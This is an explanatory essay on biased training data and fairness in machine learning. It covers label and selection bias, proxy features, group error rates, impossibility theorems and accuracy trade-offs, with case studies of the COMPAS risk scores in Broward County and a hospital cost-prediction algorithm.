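# Biased training data and the accuracy cost of fairness corrections in machine learning

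## How data come to carry discrimination, and how accuracy can hide it

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether predictive models treat some groups of people worse than others, and of how to correct the models that do. American courts consult statistical scores when deciding on bail, sentencing and parole, employers use models to filter job applications, and lenders and insurers depend on such models too. Research on the subject grew quickly after 2016, but its central definitions are older. The *Classification* chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) traces several of them to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers in educational testing wanted to know whether college entrance tests were equally valid for Black and white students.

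Most of these models come from supervised learning, in which a program works out a rule from past cases. Each case is a row in a table. Most columns hold features, the facts available at the time of the decision, such as a loan applicant's income and debts. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict, such as "repaid the loan". Developers split the rows into a training set and a test set. The program searches the training set for a relation between features and labels that produces few errors, and that relation is the model. The model turns a new person's features into a score, often an estimated probability of the outcome, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. To measure accuracy, developers run the model on the test set, which was not used in training, and calculate the share of predictions that match the labels. Accuracy therefore measures agreement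 with the record, so a wrong prediction counts as correct when it matches a wrong label.

### Four routes into the data

Label bias occurs when recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or wrong in a different direction, for one group than for another. Crime is the usual example. Nobody has a list of everyone who committed a crime, so developers use arrests instead, and arrests depend on where the police look. *Introduction*, the opening chapter by Barocas and colleagues, describes a 2016 study in which Lum and Isaac ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on police records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. Arrests made on such predictions can then enter the next round of training data. Other labels are more accurate. For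 example, courts know exactly which defendants appeared for trial.

Researchers can seldom measure label bias directly, because they usually have only the record and not what actually happened. Speeding is an exception, since a phone can log how fast a car went. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used 19.4 million location readings from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to receive a citation, and they paid 23 to 34 percent more in fines. The team found no evidence that accident or re-offence rates explained the difference. A model trained to predict speeding citations would therefore learn patterns in officers' choices as well as in driving. Car insurers already typically raise a driver's rates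 after a citation, as the researchers note in a brief for the Cato Institute.

Selection bias occurs when some groups are more likely than others to enter a dataset, so that it does not represent the population. Boston's Street Bump app detected potholes through the sensors in residents' smartphones, so it collected more data from wealthier districts, where more people owned smartphones. Complaints to city hotlines raise a similar problem that is harder to detect, because a neighbourhood with few complaints about fallen trees may have few fallen trees or few callers. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separated these explanations using duplicate reports. The first report establishes that a tree is down. The number of further reports before an inspector arrives, divided by the time from the first report to the inspection,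 estimates how fast residents report a problem once it exists. If reports arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day, the expected delay before the first one is 1/λ days. In New York, residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems at three times the rate of residents of Queens, after adjustment for the kind of incident. Reporting rates rose with a neighbourhood's income, its share of college graduates and its share of white residents.

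Health data from wearable devices have the same weakness. The review *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices* describes All of Us, a large research programme of the US National Institutes of Health. Participants who chose to share data from their own Fitbits were more often white and college-educated than the participants as a whole.

Even a perfectly representative sample can hold too few examples of a small group. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people contains about 20 of its members. That is a problem when the features a model uses mean something different in that group. Barocas and colleagues give the example of websites that try to block accounts with fake names. An unusual name is a sign of a fake in a culture where most people share a small stock of names, but a popular name is more suspicious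 where many people have unique names. A model trained mostly on data from one culture will apply that culture's rule to everybody.

A shortage of examples may do less damage than bad labels, contrary to the common view. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven datasets by deliberately damaging the training data and leaving the test data unchanged. One dataset, Adult, contains 1994 US census records labelled by whether the person earned more than $50,000. With undamaged data, the share of high earners that the model correctly identified was 8 percentage points higher among men than among women. When the researchers relabelled 20 percent of the high-earning women in the training set as low earners, the gap widened to 21 points. Removing 80 percent of the women from the training set instead gave a gap of only 9 points, and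 the gap reached 21 points only when every woman was removed. In most of the other datasets, even removing the disadvantaged group entirely made little difference.

These results suggest that adding more people to a dataset can do little good, or some harm, if their labels are wrong. When a fifth of the positive labels were flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training often produced a smaller gap than including it, though most of those differences were within the noise. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the result as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and recommend that developers use scarce, well-labelled data for testing. Their experiment is limited because the undamaged test data were random samples of the original records, and so kept any discrimination those records already contained.

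The remaining way data can carry discrimination is through the features. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that should not be a basis for unequal treatment, and a proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that reveals it. Deleting the protected attribute from the table is not enough, because the other columns usually contain the same information in another form. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason.

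Suppose that past managers underrated women, so that women's labels in the training data are too low. A model that lowers its scores for women will match those labels better than one that does not. If the column for sex is removed, training will still lower women's scores by using any combination of other columns that separates women from men, because this reduces errors against the labels. Each of those columns can be a weak clue on its own. A visit to one website is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such clues, and together they allow a good guess.

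On the Adult dataset, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict sex from the remaining features. Its AUC was 0.93, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen man and woman correctly 93 percent of the time. The income models in their experiment never received sex as a feature, yet the gap between men and women still grew when the women's labels were wrong. The damage was smaller where proxies were weak. In a set of census employment records, the other features predicted race with an AUC of only 0.68, and flipping every positive label of the non-white group raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.09. The model could not easily tell the groups apart, so the false labels lowered its scores for white people as well.

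Deleting the proxies along with the protected attribute sometimes helps. In the Adult dataset, removing the one feature most closely tied to marital status sharply reduced the gap between married and unmarried people. But proxies often carry information that the decision needs. Barocas and colleagues give the example of hiring for a programming job. Men and women tend to start programming at different ages, so years of experience is related to sex, but it is also a fair guide to skill. An employer who removes every feature related to sex may have little left to predict with.

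### Measuring errors by group

To find out whether a model treats groups differently, we have to count its errors separately for each group. For example, a hypothetical lender tests a model on 200 past borrowers, 100 each from groups A and B. The lender granted all of these loans before it had the model, so it knows whether each borrower repaid. If it turned away good applicants from one group more often at the time, the sample already has selection bias. The positive outcome is repayment, and the model selects a borrower when it would approve the loan.

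| | A: approve | A: refuse | B: approve | B: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 48 (true positives, TP) | 12 (false negatives, FN) | 32 (TP) | 8 (FN) |
| Defaulted | 12 (false positives, FP) | 28 (true negatives, TN) | 8 (FP) | 52 (TN) |

This is a confusion table, and the standard measures are ratios of its cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group with the outcome | (TP + FN) / all | 60% | 40% |
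| Selection rate | share of the group whom the model selects | (TP + FP) / all | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy | share of predictions that match the labels | (TP + TN) / all | 76% | 84% |
| Precision | share of those selected who have the outcome | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |
| Recall, or true positive rate | share of those with the outcome whom the model selects | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | share of those without the outcome whom the model selects | FP / (FP + TN) | 30% | 13% |

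Each of the common fairness criteria requires one or more such quantities to be equal across groups. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, concerns the selection rate:

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

The invented model fails it, with 60 percent against 40. Equal opportunity concerns recall, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

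P(selected | repaid, group A) = P(selected | repaid, group B)

Here the model passes, with 80 percent in both groups. Equalized odds adds the same demand for people who default:

P(selected | defaulted, group A) = P(selected | defaulted, group B)

The model fails equalized odds because it would approve 30 percent of the defaulters in group A and 13 percent of those in group B. Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity as a weaker version of equalized odds under which the decision-maker usually loses less.

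Calibration starts from the score and looks forward to the outcome. A score is calibrated across groups if it corresponds to the same real frequency of the outcome in each of them:

P(repaid | score r, group A) = P(repaid | score r, group B), for every score r

A stricter version also requires that frequency to equal r, so that among people with a score of 0.7, 70 percent repay. The invented model has only two scores, "approve" and "refuse". In both groups, 80 percent of the people approved repaid. But the model fails calibration because the people refused repaid at different rates, 30 percent in group A (12 of 40) and about 13 percent in group B (8 of 60).

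Ordinary training often produces roughly calibrated scores. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model on US census data to predict income, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups. But calibration only means that scores match how often the label occurs, so if the labels understate one group's income or creditworthiness, a calibrated score understates it as well.

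### What an overall accuracy figure leaves out

A single accuracy figure is an average in which larger groups count for more. Suppose a model is right about 95 percent of the 800 people in a majority group and 70 percent of the 200 people in a minority group. It makes 760 + 140 = 900 correct predictions for 1,000 people, so its overall accuracy is 90 percent. The minority is a fifth of the population but accounts for 60 of the 100 errors. The average hides a group's low accuracy more when the group is smaller. If the minority were 20 people in 1,000 and the accuracy rates stayed the same, the overall figure would be 94.5 percent, half a point below the majority's.

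Reporting accuracy separately for each group exposes this problem but can still hide differences in the kinds of errors a model makes. Suppose two groups each have 100 borrowers, of whom 50 would repay and 50 would default, and a model is 90 percent accurate for both. In group A, the model approves all 50 borrowers who would repay and ten who would default, so all ten errors are false positives. In group B, it refuses ten borrowers who would repay and all 50 who would default, so all ten errors are false negatives. Group A has a recall of 100 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent, compared with 80 percent and zero for group B. Group A receives 60 loans and group B receives 40, although both groups would repay at the same rate and the model is equally accurate for both.

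Which kind of error harms people depends on what a positive prediction means. If it means approval for a loan, false negatives harm applicants who would have repaid but are turned down. When a model predicts rearrest, the harm comes from false positives, which mark people as dangerous who would not have been arrested again.

Both examples assume that the labels in the test set are correct. Developers usually make the test set by setting aside part of the same records that supply the training set, so both sets draw on the same arrests, reviews or citations and leave out the same people. When a model reproduces a distortion in the labels, the test therefore counts its errors as correct predictions. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias is likely to go undetected for this reason. Their experiment could reveal its effect only because they had put false labels into the training data and kept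 them out of the test data. Measuring errors by group does not solve the problem, since recall and the false positive rate are calculated from the same labels.

### Correcting a model, and the price

Developers can intervene before, during or after training. Pre-processing corrects the training data, for example by reweighing, which gives some rows more weight than others. In-processing changes the training procedure to seek a model with both few errors and a small gap between groups. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model, most simply through group-specific thresholds, which are different cut-off scores for different groups.

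Barocas and colleagues describe the practical drawbacks of each method. In-processing can preserve the most accuracy, because the model is trained for accuracy and fairness together, but it requires access to the raw data and the training program, and a given technique often works for only one type of model. Pre-processing also requires the data, but it leaves the choice of model open. Post-processing works even on a finished model from an outside vendor, but the common objection is that it openly holds members of different groups to different cut-offs.

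A fairness-accuracy trade-off is a loss of accuracy that comes with a reduction in a measured gap between groups. Statistical parity can make such a loss unavoidable. In the lender's table, 60 people in group A repaid and 40 in group B. A perfect model would approve exactly those 100 people, which would violate statistical parity. To approve equal numbers from both groups, the lender would have to refuse good borrowers in A, approve defaulters in B, or both. That would mean at least 20 errors among 200 people, so accuracy could not exceed 90 percent. Hardt and colleagues made this objection to statistical parity and preferred equal opportunity and equalized odds, which a perfect model always satisfies.

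Equalized odds can also reduce the accuracy of real, imperfect models. When base rates differ, the most accurate model available will generally have different error rates in different groups, and a developer who forces the rates to be equal may have to make predictions worse for some people. Critics question whether that is fair. Defenders reply that when error rates are unequal, the model's mistakes harm one group more, and that publishing the rates gives developers a reason to collect better data. Barocas and colleagues report a credit-scoring analysis by Hardt's team in which a lender earned more with a single cut-off for everyone than with equalized odds, and more with equalized odds than with statistical parity. The analysis could only move cut-offs on an existing score, so a lender able to retrain the score might have lost less.

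So a measured loss of accuracy may come from the correction method rather than from fairness itself. One way to tell is to check whether the original model is on the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which neither accuracy nor fairness can be improved without worsening the other. Suppose three models are available: one with 85 percent accuracy and a 10-point gap in recall, one with 83 percent and a 4-point gap, and one with 82 percent and a 6-point gap. The 82 percent model is off the frontier because the 83 percent model is more accurate and has a smaller gap. A developer who starts with the 82 percent model can therefore narrow the gap and gain accuracy, while one who starts with the 85 percent model has to give up two points of accuracy to narrow it.

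Researchers disagree about where the models in use fall on a graph of accuracy against the gap between groups, and about how far to trust the accuracy measurements. If 20 of group B's recorded defaults were bookkeeping errors, a model that approved the 60 good borrowers in each group would be right about everyone but score only 90 percent against the lender's labels. The questions for any real system are therefore whether narrowing the gap between groups lowers measured accuracy, by how much, and whether a drop means worse predictions for the people concerned or only less agreement with a faulty record.

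## Criminal risk scores in Broward County

The best-known dispute over group error rates began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). This commercial program predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (later renamed equivant), kept the calculation secret. Staff filled in a 137-item questionnaire from defendants' answers and criminal records, and the program returned risk scores from 1 to 10. Race was not an input. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

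ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters built their dataset. Through a public records request they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then matched names and birth dates to court records. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent had errors. The label was a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The reporters counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest. Their counts give these rates:

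| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (score of 5 or more) | 59% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Recall | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because of the last two rows. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of 5 or more. Among people with a new arrest, COMPAS had rated 48 percent of the white defendants low risk, compared with 28 percent of the Black defendants. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell but still differed, at 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

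Northpointe replied that precision was about the same for both groups, and other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated. Using the same data, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that among defendants with a score of 7, 60 percent of white and 61 percent of Black defendants were arrested again. In ProPublica's own analysis, COMPAS correctly ranked pairs of defendants by risk 62.5 percent of the time for white defendants and 62.3 percent for Black defendants. Both sides' figures were correct, but they disagreed about which figures measure fairness.

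Differences in criminal history explain some of the gap in false positives. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, compared the odds of a score above 4 among people with no new arrest. The odds were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge. She also considered a simple sentencing rule that gives the longest permitted sentence for a high score and the shortest for a low score. Under this rule, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two sentences. If a high score added 12 months, Black defendants with no later arrest would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

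### Arrests instead of offences

All of these rates depend on arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some of the people recorded as not reoffending had probably committed another crime without being caught.

Suppose that 50 people out of 100 reoffend in each of two groups, and that police arrest 40 of the 50 in group A but only 20 of the 50 in group B. The recorded base rates are 40 and 20 percent. A score calibrated to these records will be twice as high on average in group A, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. The false positive rates are also unreliable, because the people with no new arrest include 10 uncaught offenders in group A and 30 in group B. The measured gap in false positive rates could be larger or smaller than the real one, depending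 on how the model scored those people.

How serious this is depends on the crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could make white defendants look safer than they are, but they expect less distortion for serious offences. They cite evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence is consistent with victims' reports. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, are less confident and cite later research in which arrest rates for violent crime still varied with the offender's race. Some researchers have changed the label instead. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, for example, uses reconviction within three years to avoid the biases of arrest data. This excludes arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but it still misses offenders whom the police never arrest.

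The dataset also has a selection problem. Defendants in jail have little opportunity to commit new crimes, so researchers can observe reoffending only among people who were free. If judges detained Black and white defendants of the same risk at different rates, the two groups left in the data are not comparable.

### Why the two sides could both be right

Even with perfect labels, Northpointe's criterion and ProPublica's would have conflicted. Chouldechova showed this with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. Take a group of *n* people with base rate *p*. The number with the outcome is *pn*, so the number of true positives is recall × *pn*. Precision determines how many false positives come with them, because for every true positive there are (1 − precision) / precision false ones. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − *p*)*n* people without the outcome gives

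false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision and the same recall but different base rates, the first factor differs and nothing else does, so the false positive rates must differ as well. For example, let precision and recall both be 60 percent in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 400 |
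| True positives (60% recall) | 300 | 240 |
| False positives (60% precision) | 200 | 160 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The only exceptions are a model that makes no false positives and one that finds no true positives. A developer can choose which of the three quantities to leave unequal, but the choice can greatly increase one kind of error. Chouldechova calculated the effect in Broward County of keeping precision for Black defendants equal to white defendants' 59 percent while lowering their false positive rate to the white level. The model would have to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, up from 28 percent. She thought it was better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ and equalise the two error rates by using a separate cut-off for each group.

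The conflict arises even without a cut-off. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: calibration in the stricter sense, with scores equal to real frequencies; equal average scores in both groups among people who have the outcome; and equal average scores in both groups among people who do not. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

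The reason is algebraic. Suppose that in both groups, people with the outcome have an average score of *y* and people without it have an average score of *x*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). With a base rate of 50 percent, this gives *x* = 1 − *y*. With a base rate of 40 percent, it gives *x* = ⅔(1 − *y*). Both equations can be true only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone else must score 0.

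Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The same limit applies to any method of producing scores, including a judge's own estimates.

### The argument that fairness costs accuracy

The impossibility result is about conflicts between fairness criteria. According to a separate argument, satisfying almost any one of these criteria reduces accuracy. I think this argument is easiest to understand if we start with a single defendant.

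Suppose a defendant's true risk, the probability of rearrest given everything known about him, is 70 percent. A prediction of rearrest will be right 70 percent of the time, and a prediction of no rearrest 30 percent. The most accurate rule therefore predicts rearrest for everyone whose risk is above 50 percent, whatever their group. Each time a fairness constraint reverses the prediction for such a defendant, the expected number of correct predictions falls by 0.4.

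If a court considers one kind of error worse than the other, the cut-off moves but the argument stays the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues let *c* be the number of violent crimes that detaining one person would have to prevent to be worthwhile. If a defendant has a probability *p* of committing a violent crime when released, detention has an expected net benefit of *p* − *c*. The best rule is to detain everyone for whom *p* is greater than *c*, and the defendant's race does not appear in the formula.

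The researchers proved that the best rule with equal detention rates or equal false positive rates across groups uses a different threshold for each group. In one of their illustrations, a court detains Black defendants whose risk is at least 20 percent and white defendants whose risk is at least 10 percent. The court would release a Black defendant with an 18 percent risk and detain a white defendant with a 12 percent risk. Swapping those two decisions would jail the same number of people and prevent 0.06 more violent crimes on average.

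Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, extended the argument to models that do not receive the protected attribute. For a constraint on selection rates, their best rule selects a person when

*p* > *c* + λ(*g* − *k*)

Here *p* is the probability of the outcome, *g* is the probability that the person belongs to a particular group, estimated from the other features, *k* is a fixed reference level, and λ sets the strength of the correction. With *c* and *k* at 0.5 and λ at 0.2, the threshold for *p* is 0.58 for a person who very likely belongs to the group (*g* = 0.9) and 0.42 for a person who very likely does not (*g* = 0.1). If group membership is an input to the model, *g* is always 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to one threshold for each group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives similar corrections for several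 protected attributes at once.

Menon and Williamson conclude that "demanding more fairness can never improve performance", because every model that satisfies a strict constraint also satisfies a looser one. The best model under the strict constraint is therefore also available under the looser one. They also show that the loss in performance is a convex function of the gap in selection rates, so each further equal reduction in the gap lowers performance by at least as much as the one before.

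A fairness constraint does not reduce accuracy, however, if the most accurate model already has a small enough gap between groups to satisfy it. Otherwise, the loss of accuracy depends on how strongly the features that predict the outcome also predict group membership. It also depends on how far the people whose predictions change are from the cut-off, since reversing a prediction for someone with a 51 percent risk loses very little accuracy.

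### The measured cost

To estimate the loss in practice, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used 3,377 of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's dataset. They trained their own risk model, without race, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, and compared rules that each detained 30 percent of defendants. The figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

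| Constraint | Detainees whom the unconstrained rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (statistical parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Without a constraint, the rule detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

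The percentages in the last column are relative increases, so they look larger than the loss of accuracy. Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of the 700 it releases would be arrested for violence. A 9 percent rise means the court releases about six more people who would be arrested for violence. Because it still detains 300, it also detains about six more who would not be. These 12 or 13 additional errors per 1,000 decisions lower accuracy by a little over one percentage point. How serious the errors are depends on the crimes and the days in jail, which an accuracy score does not measure.

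The researchers also found a legal advantage in a single threshold, because American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test, to a rule that released a Black defendant and detained an equally risky white one.

### What the argument assumes

The proof is valid, but applying it to a real system requires correct labels, a fixed set of features and a good estimate of each person's risk.

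When the outcome is any new arrest, the most doubtful assumption is that the labels are correct. If police catch white offenders less often, a white defendant with a predicted risk of 15 percent might have a true risk of 20 percent. A single threshold on predicted risk would then correspond to a different true risk for each group, and a fairness correction could bring those true risks closer together. Accuracy measured against arrests would fall even if the decisions improved. Counting only arrests for violent crimes reduces this problem but may not remove it.

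The theorem compares rules that use the same features, but collecting more informative ones can lower error rates for both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend doing so, along with raising the threshold for everyone or replacing jail with community supervision, so that mistakes do less harm. COMPAS was also not the best available model. Their own model ranked defendants correctly 75 percent of the time on the violent-crime label, compared with 73 percent for COMPAS.

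Risk estimates can also be calibrated and still be poor. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that detains anyone with an estimated risk above 30 percent, in a place where 20 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants reoffend. The court's model uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent but gives every white defendant a score of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the court applies the same threshold to everyone, but it never detains a white defendant. A careless developer could produce the same effect by using features that are informative about only one group.

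Chance also matters, because developers estimate risk from a limited number of cases. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on the COMPAS data had very different error rates for the same groups. When the researchers combined many models, accuracy matched the best published results and the gap in false positive rates was about 2 to 3 percentage points. The impossibility result still holds, since precision or recall can still differ between groups. But the findings suggest that some of the gaps reported for single models arise by chance in training, and that developers could remove them without giving up accuracy.

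### Two facts against 137 questions

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple linear model using only age and total number of previous convictions predicted recidivism almost as well as COMPAS. This suggests that COMPAS was not extracting much information from its questionnaire. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, the simpler model also had much the same racial bias as COMPAS.

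Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online, most of whom presumably had no expertise in criminal justice. Each read 50 short descriptions of Broward County defendants and guessed who would reoffend. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Predicting "no new arrest" for everyone in ProPublica's table would have been right 55 percent of the time.

Equivant, the tool's maker, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. It also criticised the lack of an independent validation sample. The first objection corrects the number of inputs but does not change the accuracy comparison.

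Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with accuracy of 64 percent for people, 65 percent for COMPAS and 68 percent for a simple statistical model. But in three other datasets, the algorithms did better than people. One of these used the same county's records with violent rearrest as the label. COMPAS was 89 percent accurate, while people were 83 percent accurate if they learned after each guess whether it was correct, and 60 percent if they did not. However, only 11 percent of those defendants had a new arrest for violence, so a model that predicted none would also have been 89 percent accurate. A better test is whether a method ranks the riskiest people highest. In a dataset from another state, with more information about each person, the half that an established risk tool ranked highest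 contained 74 percent of those who returned to prison or jail, compared with 58 percent for the half that people ranked highest.

Statistical models can be worth using, but the Broward County data contain little that a complicated model could use to outperform a simple one. Several quite different models are 65 to 68 percent accurate on these data, so a developer can choose among such models on other grounds, including fairness, and lose at most a point or two of accuracy.

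### Problems with the COMPAS data

ProPublica's files became one of the most widely used datasets in fairness research, and many researchers used them unchanged. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake. The reporters had meant to keep only people they could follow for two years, but they applied that rule only to people with no new arrest. For example, if 100 defendants were scored too late for two years of follow-up, and 30 of them were rearrested before the records ended, the reporters would have kept those 30 and dropped the other 70. The mistake made rearrest look more common than it was.

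The mistake makes the base rates of 51 and 39 percent too high, along with precision, because the extra people all count as having a new arrest. It does not affect the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people with no new arrest, to whom the reporters applied the rule correctly. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the figures that Northpointe relied on need correcting.

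Bao and colleagues list further problems. The two-year period includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, although the county used the scores to decide on release before trial. The race categories treat Hispanic as a race, and the COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether there is much crime in the defendant's neighbourhood. Judges can also ignore the scores, and some studies suggest that judges depart from the recommendations more often for Black defendants, so equal error rates in a model do not guarantee equal treatment in court. Bao and colleagues conclude that such data are a poor benchmark for methods that assume the labels are true. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) cites other researchers who recommend against using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods at all, because results taken out of context could mislead the public debate about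 criminal justice.

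## Health spending and past hires as prediction targets

In American health care, researchers have been able to compare the outcome that a widely used model predicted with better evidence of what hospitals wanted to know, because hospital records contain both. They could not similarly compare arrests in Broward County with the crimes people had actually committed.

The model selected patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and other help. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use risk scores to find the patients who need them most. Such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses one commercial tool's scores for 43,539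 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The tool's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending the following year.

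### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers tested the tool's calibration by checking whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same average outcome. They first measured the outcome as cost, which the tool was trained to predict, and then as health.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
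| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The tool was close to calibrated for cost, so a hospital that compared its predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers used earlier clinical studies to estimate that the difference in diabetes severity corresponded to a 30 percent difference in mortality.

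They also simulated a selection without this gap. Whenever a white patient above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real model would probably achieve a smaller increase, because it would have to predict patients' health over the coming year, while the simulation used their actual health in that year.

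### Why less was spent

Black patients in the sample were sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, and their care cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540. But among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

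Every patient in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two other explanations from earlier research. Black patients are more often poor, and poorer patients may live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Race can also affect care directly. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Other studies have found that Black patients trust the health system less, and that doctors judge Black patients' tolerance of pain differently. The hospital's data do not show how much each factor contributed.

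Predicting costs more accurately could not have solved the problem. Suppose two patients have identical illnesses, and the health system will spend $10,000 on one of them next year and $8,200 on the other. A perfect cost model would give the second patient a lower score. More data or a more sophisticated algorithm would only bring an imperfect model closer to that ranking.

### Changing the target

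The researchers next trained three models of their own on the same features, changing only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For each model, the researchers calculated what share of the test set's spending and illness the highest-scoring 3 percent of patients accounted for.

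| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the selected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A model that predicted chronic conditions instead of total costs selected patients who accounted for 12.1 percent of spending rather than 16.5 percent, so it was about a quarter worse at finding expensive patients. But the patients it selected had about 40 percent more illness and accounted for almost as much of the avoidable costs, and the Black share of the group nearly doubled.

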